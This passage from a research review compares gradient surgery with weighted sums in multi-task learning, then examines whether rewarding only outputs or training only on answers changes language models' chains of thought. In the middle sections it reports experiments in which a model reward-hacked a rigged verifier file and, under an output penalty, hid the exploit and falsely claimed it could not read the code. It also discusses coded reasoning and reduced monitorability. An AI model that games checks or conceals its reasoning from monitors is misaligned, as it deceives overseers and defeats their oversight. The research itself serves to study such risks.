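Yu and colleagues prove two theorems about PCGrad with two tasks. The first applies when both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the gradient of their sum changes at a rate of at most L. With a step size of at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. At such a point each projection removes the whole gradient, so the update is zero and training stops, possibly far from the minimum. They expect this to be rare in practice, because gradients estimated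 from small batches are too noisy to be exactly opposite.

The second theorem drops the convexity assumption. Under it, a single PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as an ordinary step if the cosine is at most −Φ, the curvature is high and the step is large. These conditions are strict enough that neither conflicting pair in the table meets all three, whatever the curvature. PCGrad can still help when they fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. Yu and colleagues also tracked the conditions while training a robot arm to reach for a point and press a button. When the gradients conflicted, the conditions on angle and length held most of the time until the agent began to learn the second task.

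In the reported experiments, PCGrad learned all ten robot tasks and about 70% of a harder set of 50. Separate agents eventually did equally well but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset that the researchers divided into 20 tasks, one network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a more elaborate architecture raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

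CAGrad, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced a year later, starts from the average gradient g₀ and looks nearby for a direction that is better for the worst-off task:

maximize over d: minᵢ (gᵢ · d), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The constant c sets how far the update may move from the average. For the second row of the table, g₀ is (−0.5, 2), which hurts task 1. With c = 0.5, CAGrad changes it to about (0.53, 2), which helps both tasks. With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent. Liu and colleagues prove that for any c below 1, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where the slope is zero. They criticize PCGrad because it may stop at any Pareto-optimal point (one where no task can improve without another getting worse), and which one it reaches depends largely on the starting parameters.

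### Does a plain weighted sum do as well?

In 2022, two groups reported that most of these gains disappear when researchers take the same care with the baseline, which is simply ordinary training on the sum of the task losses, perhaps with a fixed weight on each.

Kurin and colleagues compared an unweighted sum of the task losses with PCGrad and several other specialized methods in the same test setup. They used images of two overlapping handwritten digits, CelebA, street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and Meta-World, the robot benchmark from the PCGrad paper. They also applied standard single-task training techniques to every method, such as dropout, penalties on large weights and early stopping. No method consistently beat the plain sum. On CelebA, the confidence intervals largely overlapped, though each method had only three runs, and PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain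 sum because it computes 40 separate gradients over the whole network.

The Meta-World results challenge the original finding most directly, because ordinary training had failed to learn half the tasks there. Kurin and colleagues attribute that failure largely to missing reward normalization: some tasks give much larger rewards than others unless the researcher rescales them. They normalized the rewards, stored more past experience for the agent to learn from and penalized large weights. The plain sum then matched PCGrad on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant, and a PCGrad run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

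They argue that the specialized methods mainly reduce overfitting. Without any regularization, the plain sum on CelebA quickly drove every task's training loss toward its minimum, so conflict can't have been stopping the tasks from learning the training data. The plain sum did generalize poorly to new photos, but stopping the training earlier was enough to fix that. They also found that GradDrop, which randomly drops gradient entries where tasks disagree in sign, did no better than a version that ignored the signs.

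Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the weights on the task losses at every step. In the first row of the table, the PCGrad update (0.8, 1.4) equals 1.5g₁ + 1.4g₂. This update is 44% longer than the plain sum, but its direction differs by only about three degrees. Much of the extra length may not matter with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales its steps.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether a specialized method can reach a combination of results that no fixed weighting reaches. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, and kept the models small so that the languages would compete. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models with ordinary methods, one for each combination of nine ways of dividing the training data between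 the languages and six learning rates. The best of these models formed a curve of trade-offs, for example with better French at one end and better Chinese at the other.

PCGrad and the other specialized methods landed on that curve, not beyond it. Xin and colleagues plotted the task weights the methods implied and found that they barely changed during most runs, so the methods were in effect equivalent to a fixed weighting. For translation from English to French and Romanian, where Romanian had about 610,000 training examples and French nearly 41 million, a data mix of roughly 30/70 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The specialized methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse.

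Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues point out that a model with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum of the losses, runs at about that slower speed, and it improved results on both languages.

They also explain how so many papers could have found gains. Published error rates on CelebA range from 8.71% to 9.99% for the weighted sum and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad. In their own tests, the weighted sum had an error of 9.23% and PCGrad 9.35%, so the spread between papers is about ten times the difference between methods. Part of the spread comes from papers that reported results on validation data, which researchers also use to choose their settings. Kurin and colleagues count the PCGrad paper among these. Tuning also contributes. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates added six to seven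 times as much variation to the translation results as changing the random seed did. A researcher who tunes a new method slightly better than its baseline can easily mistake the difference for progress.

The two groups disagree on some points. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough on Cityscapes, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models there gave one of the two tasks less than a fifth of the weight. Xin and colleagues also doubt that the specialized methods regularize effectively, because of the Romanian result. Their own approach requires training dozens of models to find the right weights. Their experiments covered only supervised learning, so the evidence against PCGrad in reinforcement learning comes mainly from Kurin and colleagues' Meta-World runs.

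### Trade-offs that no weighting reaches

A theorem supports Xin and colleagues' view. If all the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal results) minimizes some weighted sum of them. But neural networks don't have convex losses, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that the theorem's conclusion fails for networks only slightly more complicated than linear regression.

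For example, suppose only three models are possible, with losses of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two tasks. The third is Pareto-optimal, because moving to either of the others makes one task worse. But if task 1 has weight w and task 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted losses are 10(1 − w), 10w and 6. At least one of the first two is always 5 or less, so no weighting selects the third model.

Hu and colleagues study networks with one shared linear layer and a linear head for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own best loss, so there is no trade-off. If it has fewer, improving one task can worsen another. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces that meet in creases, and minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses can't reach a balanced solution that lies in a crease. They give exact conditions under which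 weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front when the shared layer has only one unit, or one fewer than the number of tasks. These conditions rarely hold. In the one-unit case with randomly drawn tasks, the probability that they hold falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with a one-unit shared layer to predict the torque at three joints of a robot arm. They fitted 100,000 models with random weightings of the three tasks, and nearly all of them did well on one or two joints and badly on the rest. Two versions of MGDA, an older method for finding updates that improve every task, produced balanced solutions that none of the 100,000 models had reached.

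Hu and colleagues say their result doesn't overturn the experiments of Xin and colleagues. They present it as a gap in the theory, since nobody can yet explain why weighted sums work so well in large nonlinear networks. Large networks may be more like the wide case, where the tasks hardly compete. Hu and colleagues did not test PCGrad and don't endorse any particular method. They also give a simple way to get balanced results with weighted sums, by choosing at random between two trained models for each input. In the example with three models, a coin flip between the first two gives an average loss of 5 on each task, better than the balanced model's 6.

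A well-tuned weighted sum is therefore the sensible default for a developer who cares about performance, and gradient surgery is worth the extra computation only if it performs better on the task at hand.

### Language models in 2026

Language-model researchers now use these methods when they want one model to satisfy several goals, and the old dispute has come with them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the best case for gradient surgery in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They fine-tuned models on pairs of summaries, with one loss favoring the higher-quality summary and another favoring the shorter one. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the two losses pulled in exactly opposite directions for those pairs. A weighted sum of the losses usually improved whichever goal had more weight and worsened the other. A modified CAGrad improved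 both and reached better trade-offs on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Ordinary CAGrad did less well because it moved too far toward the goal the user cared about less. When the user gave the second goal a weight of 0.2, CAGrad's correction often gave it much more. Chen and colleagues therefore capped each goal's share of the correction at the weight the user had chosen. They tried five weightings for each method, but they also tuned c, a setting the weighted sum doesn't have, separately for different kinds of models. After the CelebA episode, this extra tuning is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain.

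A model can't prefer both the longer and the shorter of two summaries, however many parameters it has, so the conflict between those goals comes mostly from the goals themselves. Reasoning and output, however, are different texts, so a model with enough capacity could in principle mention a shortcut in one and leave it out of the other.

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often gradients conflict in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and computed a separate gradient over all trainable parameters for each. With a plain sum of the gradients, they recorded no conflicts, and the average cosine was positive for most of the training. PCGrad had nothing to project, so its update was the same as the plain sum. PCGrad's final scores were 5.21 for helpfulness and 6.71 for harmlessness, against 5.19 and 6.70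 with the sum, and these differences are well within the variation between runs. CAGrad scored slightly lower on both.

Fang and colleagues' own method scored 5.59 and 6.90. Most of its advantage came from rebalancing the two gradients when they already agreed, so that the larger one didn't dominate. The gradients did conflict late in training, and projecting those conflicts away, in 6.5% of steps on average, added a little more. Since the method amounts to adjusting two weights at each step, the obvious baseline is a carefully tuned fixed weighting, but their comparison of gradient rules includes only an equal weighting.

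Outside language models, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, monitor a conflict ratio while training robots to search an area without being exposed. When the gradients agree, their method concentrates on whichever goal is furthest from its target. When conflict rises, it moves back toward a plain weighted sum for stability. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, treated conflict as a reason to abandon the weighted sum.

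*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether PCGrad improves the results of its method. The method trains language models to favor Korean drinks, for example, when a sentence is about Korean culture, and to have no preference when a sentence gives no cultural cue. Both goals update the same LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the frozen original model. To handle conflicts between the goals, the researchers used a version of PCGrad that projects more gently for whichever goal is further from its target. When they replaced it with a plain weighted sum and kept everything else the same, both bias scores stayed essentially unchanged. They describe the projection as a safeguard, not the source of their improvement.

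### From task performance to unchanged behavior

Fang and colleagues monitored how two objectives interacted in the shared weights of a 4-billion-parameter language model as it trained. Their method calculates a separate gradient for each objective, then uses only the lengths of the two gradients and their inner product. Researchers could use the same method to make the missing comparison between reasoning and output tokens.

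In multi-task learning, a positive inner product between two tasks' gradients is desirable because progress on one task helps the other, so PCGrad leaves those gradients unchanged. But a positive inner product also carries a penalty on the output into the reasoning, as in the toy model, and PCGrad would not prevent this because it would treat the two tasks as compatible. This does not settle whether a different kind of projection could protect the reasoning.

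A developer who wants the reasoning to stay as it was would prefer an inner product of zero. Yu and colleagues compared PCGrad with an earlier method that pushes the cosines between tasks toward zero, and PCGrad performed much better. They take this as evidence that positive transfer is worth keeping. The result also suggests that independence between tasks can lower performance.

The benchmarks in the weighted-sum dispute report accuracy, error or success rates, so they don't measure how well any of these methods would keep one task's behavior fixed. A model can keep its score while changing how it produces its outputs. The benchmarks also give every task its own loss, so if an update for one task damages another, training on the damaged task's loss counteracts the damage. An output-only reward counteracts a change in the reasoning only if the change also lowers the reward.

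Lee and colleagues come closest to testing that situation, because their scores measure the model's preferences and they switched off one loss at a time. The bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks an item from another culture, in practice a Western one, above a local one. For the original Llama-3.1-8B, their baseline figures imply an average score of about 36 on sentences about the local culture across the ten language settings. When they trained only on sentences without a cultural cue, aiming for balance there, the score on sentences about the local culture rose to 54.6. The model treated local and Western items more evenly in sentences where it should have favored the local ones, although no loss applied to those sentences. The adapters were all in the attention layers, so this change can't have come through the last-layer matrix, where Tomihari's formula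 predicts that words rise and fall together.

The opposite test is harder to interpret. A model trained without the loss for neutral sentences scored 37 on them, where 50 means no preference. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to spillover from the culture-specific training. But the original model already averaged 38.9 on neutral sentences in five of the ten language settings, so much of the gap may be bias that predates this training.

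Their method also includes a drift penalty, which grows as the model's preferences on neutral sentences move away from those of the original model. When the researchers turned off this penalty but kept the other losses, the neutral score rose from 53.3 to 58.8, while the score on culture-specific sentences stayed at about 15. The penalty therefore limited the change on neutral sentences with almost no effect on culture-specific ones. But it required putting a loss on the behavior the researchers wanted to preserve, and a developer who trains only on outputs has chosen not to put a loss on the chain of thought.

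## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward only the output

The simplest way to test for feedback spillover is to penalize something in a model's output and see whether it also disappears from the reasoning. In 2025, a research team tried this in three setups with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, and the penalties made the reasoning less explicit in all three. Other researchers have rewarded models only for correct answers and measured whether the reasoning became more informative, with mixed results.

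### Penalizing a word

The team used Reasoning Gym, a collection of text puzzles that a program can grade. The reward had one term for solving the puzzle and another that penalized some property of the output. Neither term depended on the chain of thought. The team trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that applies the same reward to the reasoning and the output.

In the first puzzle, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learns which of them activate a detector. It then has to say whether a new object would also activate the detector and briefly explain its answer. The team penalized the word "detector" in the explanation. Across many runs, the word also became rarer in the chain of thought, and in some runs it disappeared.

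In the second setup, the model had a computer terminal and a file containing a program that checks answers. The puzzle, Largest Island, is to find the size of the largest connected group of 1s in a grid of 0s and 1s. The team added a random nonzero number to the stored answer, so a correct count always failed. To pass, the model had to look up the stored answer in the file or alter the program.

The file stored its answer in a variable called GROUND_TRUTH, and the team penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output. The phrase also almost vanished from the reasoning, with no loss of performance. The model still read the variable, but its reasoning typically called the contents "the answer". In one example it wrote that the verifier was expecting the answer 22. This was closer to rewording than to concealment, because a reader could still tell from the chain of thought that the model knew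 what the program would accept.

### Penalizing an admission

In a third set of runs, the team replaced the word penalty with a judge, another language model called GPT-4.1-mini, which scored whether the output mentioned reading the checking program's code. When scoring the output, the judge received only the short explanation that accompanied each command, not the command or the chain of thought. The team also used the judge to score the chain of thought, but only as a measurement.

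Over 10,000 training episodes, mentions of reading the code became rarer in both the output and the reasoning. Early in training, chains of thought typically mentioned that the code was available and that the stored answer was 7, then compared this with the grid. Later ones just started counting the island again. In most episodes, the output showed some form of concealment, such as a claim that the model couldn't read the code, made in the same turn that it read it. Nothing like this appeared in runs without the penalty.

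The pass rate was 93.8% without a penalty and 82.6% with the judge penalty. One longer run, of 40,000 episodes, reached 87%, and the judge's penalty score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, meaning the reasoning rarely mentioned reading the code. Since an honest count could not pass, the model must have kept exploiting the file in most episodes. In some of the failed episodes, it may have stopped using the file and so had no exploit to mention. The team was reluctant to conclude much from the longer run about how much the penalty lowers performance, and thought the effect might grow with more training.

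The researchers did not have to search hard for these results. The two penalized words were the first they tried. They tested several judge prompts, stopping when one worked as a penalty on the output. An outside reader spent two hours reviewing the judge code and found no errors, but did not finish it.

### Objections to the puzzle experiments

Several readers suspected that the word penalties had just made the penalized words rarer everywhere, as Tomihari's last-layer formula would predict. The team agreed that this was a strong reason to distrust the word results on their own, and said it was the main reason they tried the judge. The judge penalty's effect is harder to explain this way, although a few words such as "verifier" and "code" could account for much of what the judge detected.

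Another version of the objection is that writing a word makes it more likely to come up again, so the model does best never to introduce it. The team replied that this is what they mean by conditional spillover, which is one of their explanations for the result. The penalized word also became rarer in some runs where separate models wrote the reasoning and the output, so shared weights can't be the only cause.

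A more serious problem is that the team had tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B. One reader suspected that it processes its reasoning and its answer as one long response, and expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between the two. The team planned to use larger models next, but these experiments don't show how much spillover to expect in them.

Some evidence suggests that models can treat their reasoning and their answers differently. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so part of this gap would appear even if a model treated the two alike. The figures also don't show what would happen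 if a developer penalized such acknowledgments in the answers.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that training a model's responses can draw on behavior from its chain of thought. They rewarded three sizes of Qwen3 for correct math answers in the models' non-thinking mode, where the software inserts an empty reasoning block and the model goes straight to its response. The responses came to resemble the models' own chains of thought. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. When the researchers multiplied the weight changes from training by three, 51% of responses contained the marker that ends a chain of thought, even though the model had never opened one.

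Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the internal activations moved toward the thinking mode. The shift was 21% of the distance between the modes in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 40% in the 4-billion model and 56% in the 8-billion model. Larger models therefore may not automatically keep the two modes further apart, though 8 billion parameters is still small. The experiment showed reasoning habits appearing in the response, but it did not test the direction that matters for monitoring, which is whether a penalty on the response would change the reasoning.

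A third objection is that the puzzle models only left out a statement, which is not the same as reasoning in code. A model that had to think out loud to carry out a harmful plan would probably need to hide the plan inside innocent-looking text, a practice called steganography. The team agreed, and expected that it would be difficult to produce coded reasoning with an output penalty.

Coded reasoning has appeared when researchers penalized the chain of thought itself. In a task about what different characters know, penalizing a few names led a model to replace names with nicknames or filler tokens, including names it had not seen in training. The replacements could still serve the same purpose in its reasoning. One of the people involved pointed out that an output penalty might not have this effect, because the model has finished reasoning by the time it writes its output and can simply leave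 the names out.

The objection that limits the result most is that the model could copy a number from the file without writing that it had read it, so it could drop that statement without doing worse on the task. One reader proposed a harder version of the detector puzzle, in which one detector responds to warm colors, another to soft objects and a third to round ones. A final detector goes off only if the warm-color detector and at least one of the other two do. A small model would probably have to write about the detectors to get the answer, so a penalty on mentioning them would compete with the task reward.

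But many of the statements that monitors rely on, such as the "Let's hack" remarks in Baker and colleagues' experiments, are also unnecessary for the task. The puzzle experiments suggest that output penalties can remove such remarks, but don't show what happens to reasoning the model needs for the task.

### What a reward for correct answers does

Rewarding only correct answers sometimes makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) cite two 2025 papers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Monitoring Monitorability*, that reported early gains of this kind, often followed by a plateau or a decline. To find out when the gains occur, Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the model from the puzzle experiments, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded correct answers and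 gave a small bonus for using the reasoning format.

Most of their tests add a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors option B. A separate model reads the response and judges whether the hint influenced it. The score is

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₁ × TNR₂)

TPR is the share of hint-following responses that the monitor flags, adjusted for those that would have given the same answer without the hint. TNR₁ is the share of responses it correctly clears when there was no hint, and TNR₂ is the share it correctly clears when the model ignored the hint. A monitor with a TPR of 0.6 and both TNRs at 0.9 scores 0.54.

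| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Math | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These are averages over both models and several sets of test questions, and individual results could be much worse. For example, training Qwen3-4B on science questions significantly lowered its monitorability on code. Across the experiments, better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

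The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several measurements would look like an improvement from random variation alone. Differences between single training runs should also be interpreted with caution. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that decide when to act and when to abstain, repeated training with an accuracy reward from three random seeds and found more variation among those runs than among the results of different reward schemes.

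After 400 steps of math training, the smaller model averaged 0.39 when trained on easy problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model rarely solves the hard problems, so training has few successes to reinforce. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192.

The gains may not mean that the answer depends more on the reasoning. More monitorable checkpoints generally attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and answering, but often attended less to the reasoning when answering. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by referring to everything in the prompt, including hints, while reaching its answer some other way. To check this, they changed the conclusion of a chain of thought and tested whether the answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, this measure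 rose and fell with the hint score on most tasks, but the match was less consistent in the smaller model.

### When the reasoning becomes idle

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested dependence more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, including Largest Island without the rigged file. To measure causal importance, they cut the chain of thought short at each token and recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's answer. To measure sufficiency, they removed the stated answer from the reasoning and asked a stronger model to work it out. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the stronger model gave the same answer whether or not it saw the question.

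Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to reason. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model's chain of thought shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

Both measures probably ended up low on some tasks because the model didn't need to reason on them. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer directly, and on these tasks they did about as well as copies trained with reasoning. On the remaining tasks, the copies trained with reasoning were 18 points more accurate on average.

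Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On hard competition math, which the researchers tested separately, accuracy rose by nearly that much, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Xiong and colleagues' finding about hard problems is compatible with this. Training strengthens reasoning only if the task requires it and the model succeeds often enough to learn from the task.

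Other researchers have mostly found that correctness rewards fail to improve faithfulness. *FaithRL* (2026) compared each step of a model's reasoning with a reference solution and counted 51.4% of the steps as faithful before training. Training with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, did not meaningfully raise that share. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell in models that answer questions about images. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents often reasoned unfaithfully even when their answers were right. These papers define faithfulness differently, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of decline.

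A correctness reward also doesn't directly encourage readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that in earlier methods, nearly all the training signal came from text that people had written or judged, which favored legible writing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to school math problems. They had other models predict the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For small Llama and Gemma models, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could solve many of the problems before training, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

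Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting "language drift" limits the reward a model can earn. Their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must become hard to read in order to perform well. A model that reasoned in perfect English and was completely certain of the right answer would have infinite drift, since human writers sometimes give other answers. Still, a comparison of existing models gives some cause for concern. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models and found that those from the highest-performing models were among the least useful to weaker models trying to finish the same task.

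### Why an output penalty has a different effect

The conditional route explains much of this pattern. Training reinforces a chain of thought according to r(c), the average reward of the outputs that follow it. Suppose that including some statement in the reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by g and the chance of a penalized output by h. If the penalty is λ, the statement changes r(c) by

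g − λh

With a plain correctness reward, λ is zero, and training favors statements that help the model solve the task. These are often the statements a monitor needs to follow the solution. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains theoretically how rewarding only the final answer can produce thinking in this way. If a statement doesn't help, g is zero and the reward doesn't affect whether the model keeps it, so the reasoning can become vague or stop mattering, as it did on many of the Reasoning Gym tasks.

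An output penalty lowers the expected reward for writing down the stored answer if doing so makes the output more likely to admit to reading the file. Suppose writing it down raises the model's chance of passing from 0.80 to 0.95 and the chance of that admission from 0.1 to 0.6. With a penalty of 0.2, writing it down changes the expected reward by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so training favors it. With a penalty of 0.5, the change is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, so training discourages it. If writing down the answer doesn't help the model pass at all, any penalty discourages it, which was probably close to what happened in the rigged puzzle.

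Rewarding the form of the output can make reasoning either more or less informative. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the largest early gain came from instruction-following data, where the reward depends on whether the output meets stated requirements. Writing those requirements down in the reasoning presumably helps the model meet them.

This account leaves out parametric spillover. The puzzle experiments measured only the combined effect of the two routes, so we can't tell from their single-model results how much of the spillover came from each. To estimate the conditional part, one could fix a chain of thought, sample many outputs after it, and compare their average reward with the average for the same chain of thought without the penalized statement.

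Commercial chatbots often learn from preference models, whose scores reflect both how useful a response is and how good it looks. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) used an early method of this kind, which showed a judge only the response but also trained the model on the thoughts that preceded it. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, did the same on a larger scale, training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a preference model that scored only the response. Llama's reasoning grew longer, and the model began to list the constraints in a request and revise its plans. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) found that when a model was trained to write very long texts, its reasoning stopped getting longer once further planning no longer improved the result.

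In these cases, the reward shaped the reasoning mainly by making it more useful for writing a good response. Korbak and colleagues worried that the reward might also make the reasoning more pleasing and less candid. To test that, researchers would have to pick something that preference models tend to score lower, such as an admission of guessing, and count how often it appears in the reasoning before and after training.

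## Supervised fine-tuning on answers and the loss of reasoning

The puzzle experiments couldn't separate the conditional route from the effect of shared weights. Supervised fine-tuning on answers removes that route because the model generates no text during training, so no reward can favor one chain of thought over another. If the loss excludes the reasoning and the model still reasons differently afterwards, the change must have come through the shared weights.

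Many developers train on answers alone out of necessity. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that written reasoning is expensive to collect from people, and that closed models often show only their answers. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, on medical answers without reasoning. Its average response shrank from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

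An average length doesn't show whether the model reasoned a little less on every question or stopped reasoning on some of them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured this directly.

### What to put where the reasoning would go

A reasoning model expects a block of reasoning, marked by tags, before the answer. If the data contains none, the developer has to decide what to put there and which tokens to include in the loss. Twist and colleagues compared four options:

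- **No block.** The answer follows the question directly.
- **Empty block.** The example has an opening tag, a closing tag and then the answer, and the loss covers all of it.
- **Masked block.** The text is the same, but the loss leaves out the empty block.
- **Answer only.** The loss leaves out the question as well as the empty block.

Leaving an empty reasoning block unmasked directly trains the model to close the block as soon as it opens it, and so to skip reasoning. Omitting the block can have the same effect, though less visibly. Most reasoning models begin a response by writing the opening tag. Training on a response without the block makes the first word of the answer more likely at that position, and because the probabilities there add up to one, the tag becomes less likely.

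Neither of these is feedback spillover, because the loss acts directly on the point where the model decides whether to reason. The masked formats apply no loss there, so if reasoning still disappears, that is feedback spillover. The answer-only format gives the cleanest test because it also excludes the question's tokens from the loss.

### What happened to the reasoning

Twist and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each answer contained an explanation and a final result, but no separate reasoning.

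These runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) at rank 16. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, giving W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are thin matrices, the rank r is the dimension they share, and α scales the correction. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million frozen weights and a correction with only 131,072 trainable numbers. The correction applies to every token the model reads or writes, so ordinary LoRA doesn't separate reasoning from answers.

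Every 100 steps, the researchers tested each model on 256 questions each from chemistry, school math and coding. They counted a response's reasoning as valid if the reasoning block was complete, nonempty and distinguishable from the answer. Otherwise they classed it as empty, missing or truncated (the model never closed the block). The table shows the percentage of responses with valid reasoning before training and after 2,000 steps, averaged over two runs.

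| Model and test | Before | No block | Empty block | Masked block | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 73 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 83 |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 98 | 96 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 73 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 82 |
| Nemotron-7B, math | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 57 | 0 | 71 | 62 | 54 |
| Llama-R1-8B, math | 94 | 59 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
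| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 84 | 59 | 62 | 62 | 71 |
| Olmo-3-7B, math | 100 | 45 | 80 | 69 | 53 |

Direct supervision was very effective at removing reasoning. With the empty block, Qwen3-8B's valid rate on chemistry fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700. Accuracy on chemistry rose from 28.9% to 54.1%, so someone who checked only the answers would have thought the training had succeeded.

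In the answer-only column, three of the four models kept about as much reasoning as before, or more. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B gained on chemistry because fewer of their chains of thought were cut off. Each figure has an uncertainty of up to about 7 points, so Llama-R1-8B's drop from 57% to 54% could be noise. For these models, any spillover was too small for Twist and colleagues to detect, and most of the damage in the unmasked runs came from training the model not to reason.

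Olmo-3-7B is the exception. Its valid rate on math fell from almost 100% to 53%, even though the training data was from chemistry and the loss covered only answers.

Final chemistry accuracy with the answer-only loss was 7 points lower than with no block for Qwen3-8B, 16 points lower for Llama-R1-8B and about 4 points lower for Nemotron-7B. A model could therefore do well on this task by giving up reasoning, which makes it more impressive that reasoning survived under the masks.

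Even without a mask, the models seem to have learned when to skip reasoning, rather than simply losing the ability to reason. Nemotron-7B stopped reasoning on chemistry but kept reasoning on nearly every math problem. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on math or code instead, with the empty block, it usually lost the most reasoning in the subject it had trained on. How far the skipping spread to other subjects depended on the model and the format. Qwen3-14B also stopped reasoning on chemistry in the unmasked runs and kept reasoning in the masked ones, so the pattern isn't limited to the smallest models.

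Llama-R1-8B's result with the empty block is unexplained. The model had already skipped reasoning on 43% of chemistry questions before training, and a loss that should have made it skip more often instead raised its valid rate to 71%.

### Why Olmo behaved differently

Olmo's chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation, supplies the opening tag, so the model can't skip the block by failing to open it, and nearly all its failures were truncated reasoning. Most of the truncated chemistry responses hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, so running out of room would explain those results, but it doesn't explain the math results. In one run with no block, 55.1% of math responses were truncated but only 0.4% had reached the limit, and the rest ended before the block closed.

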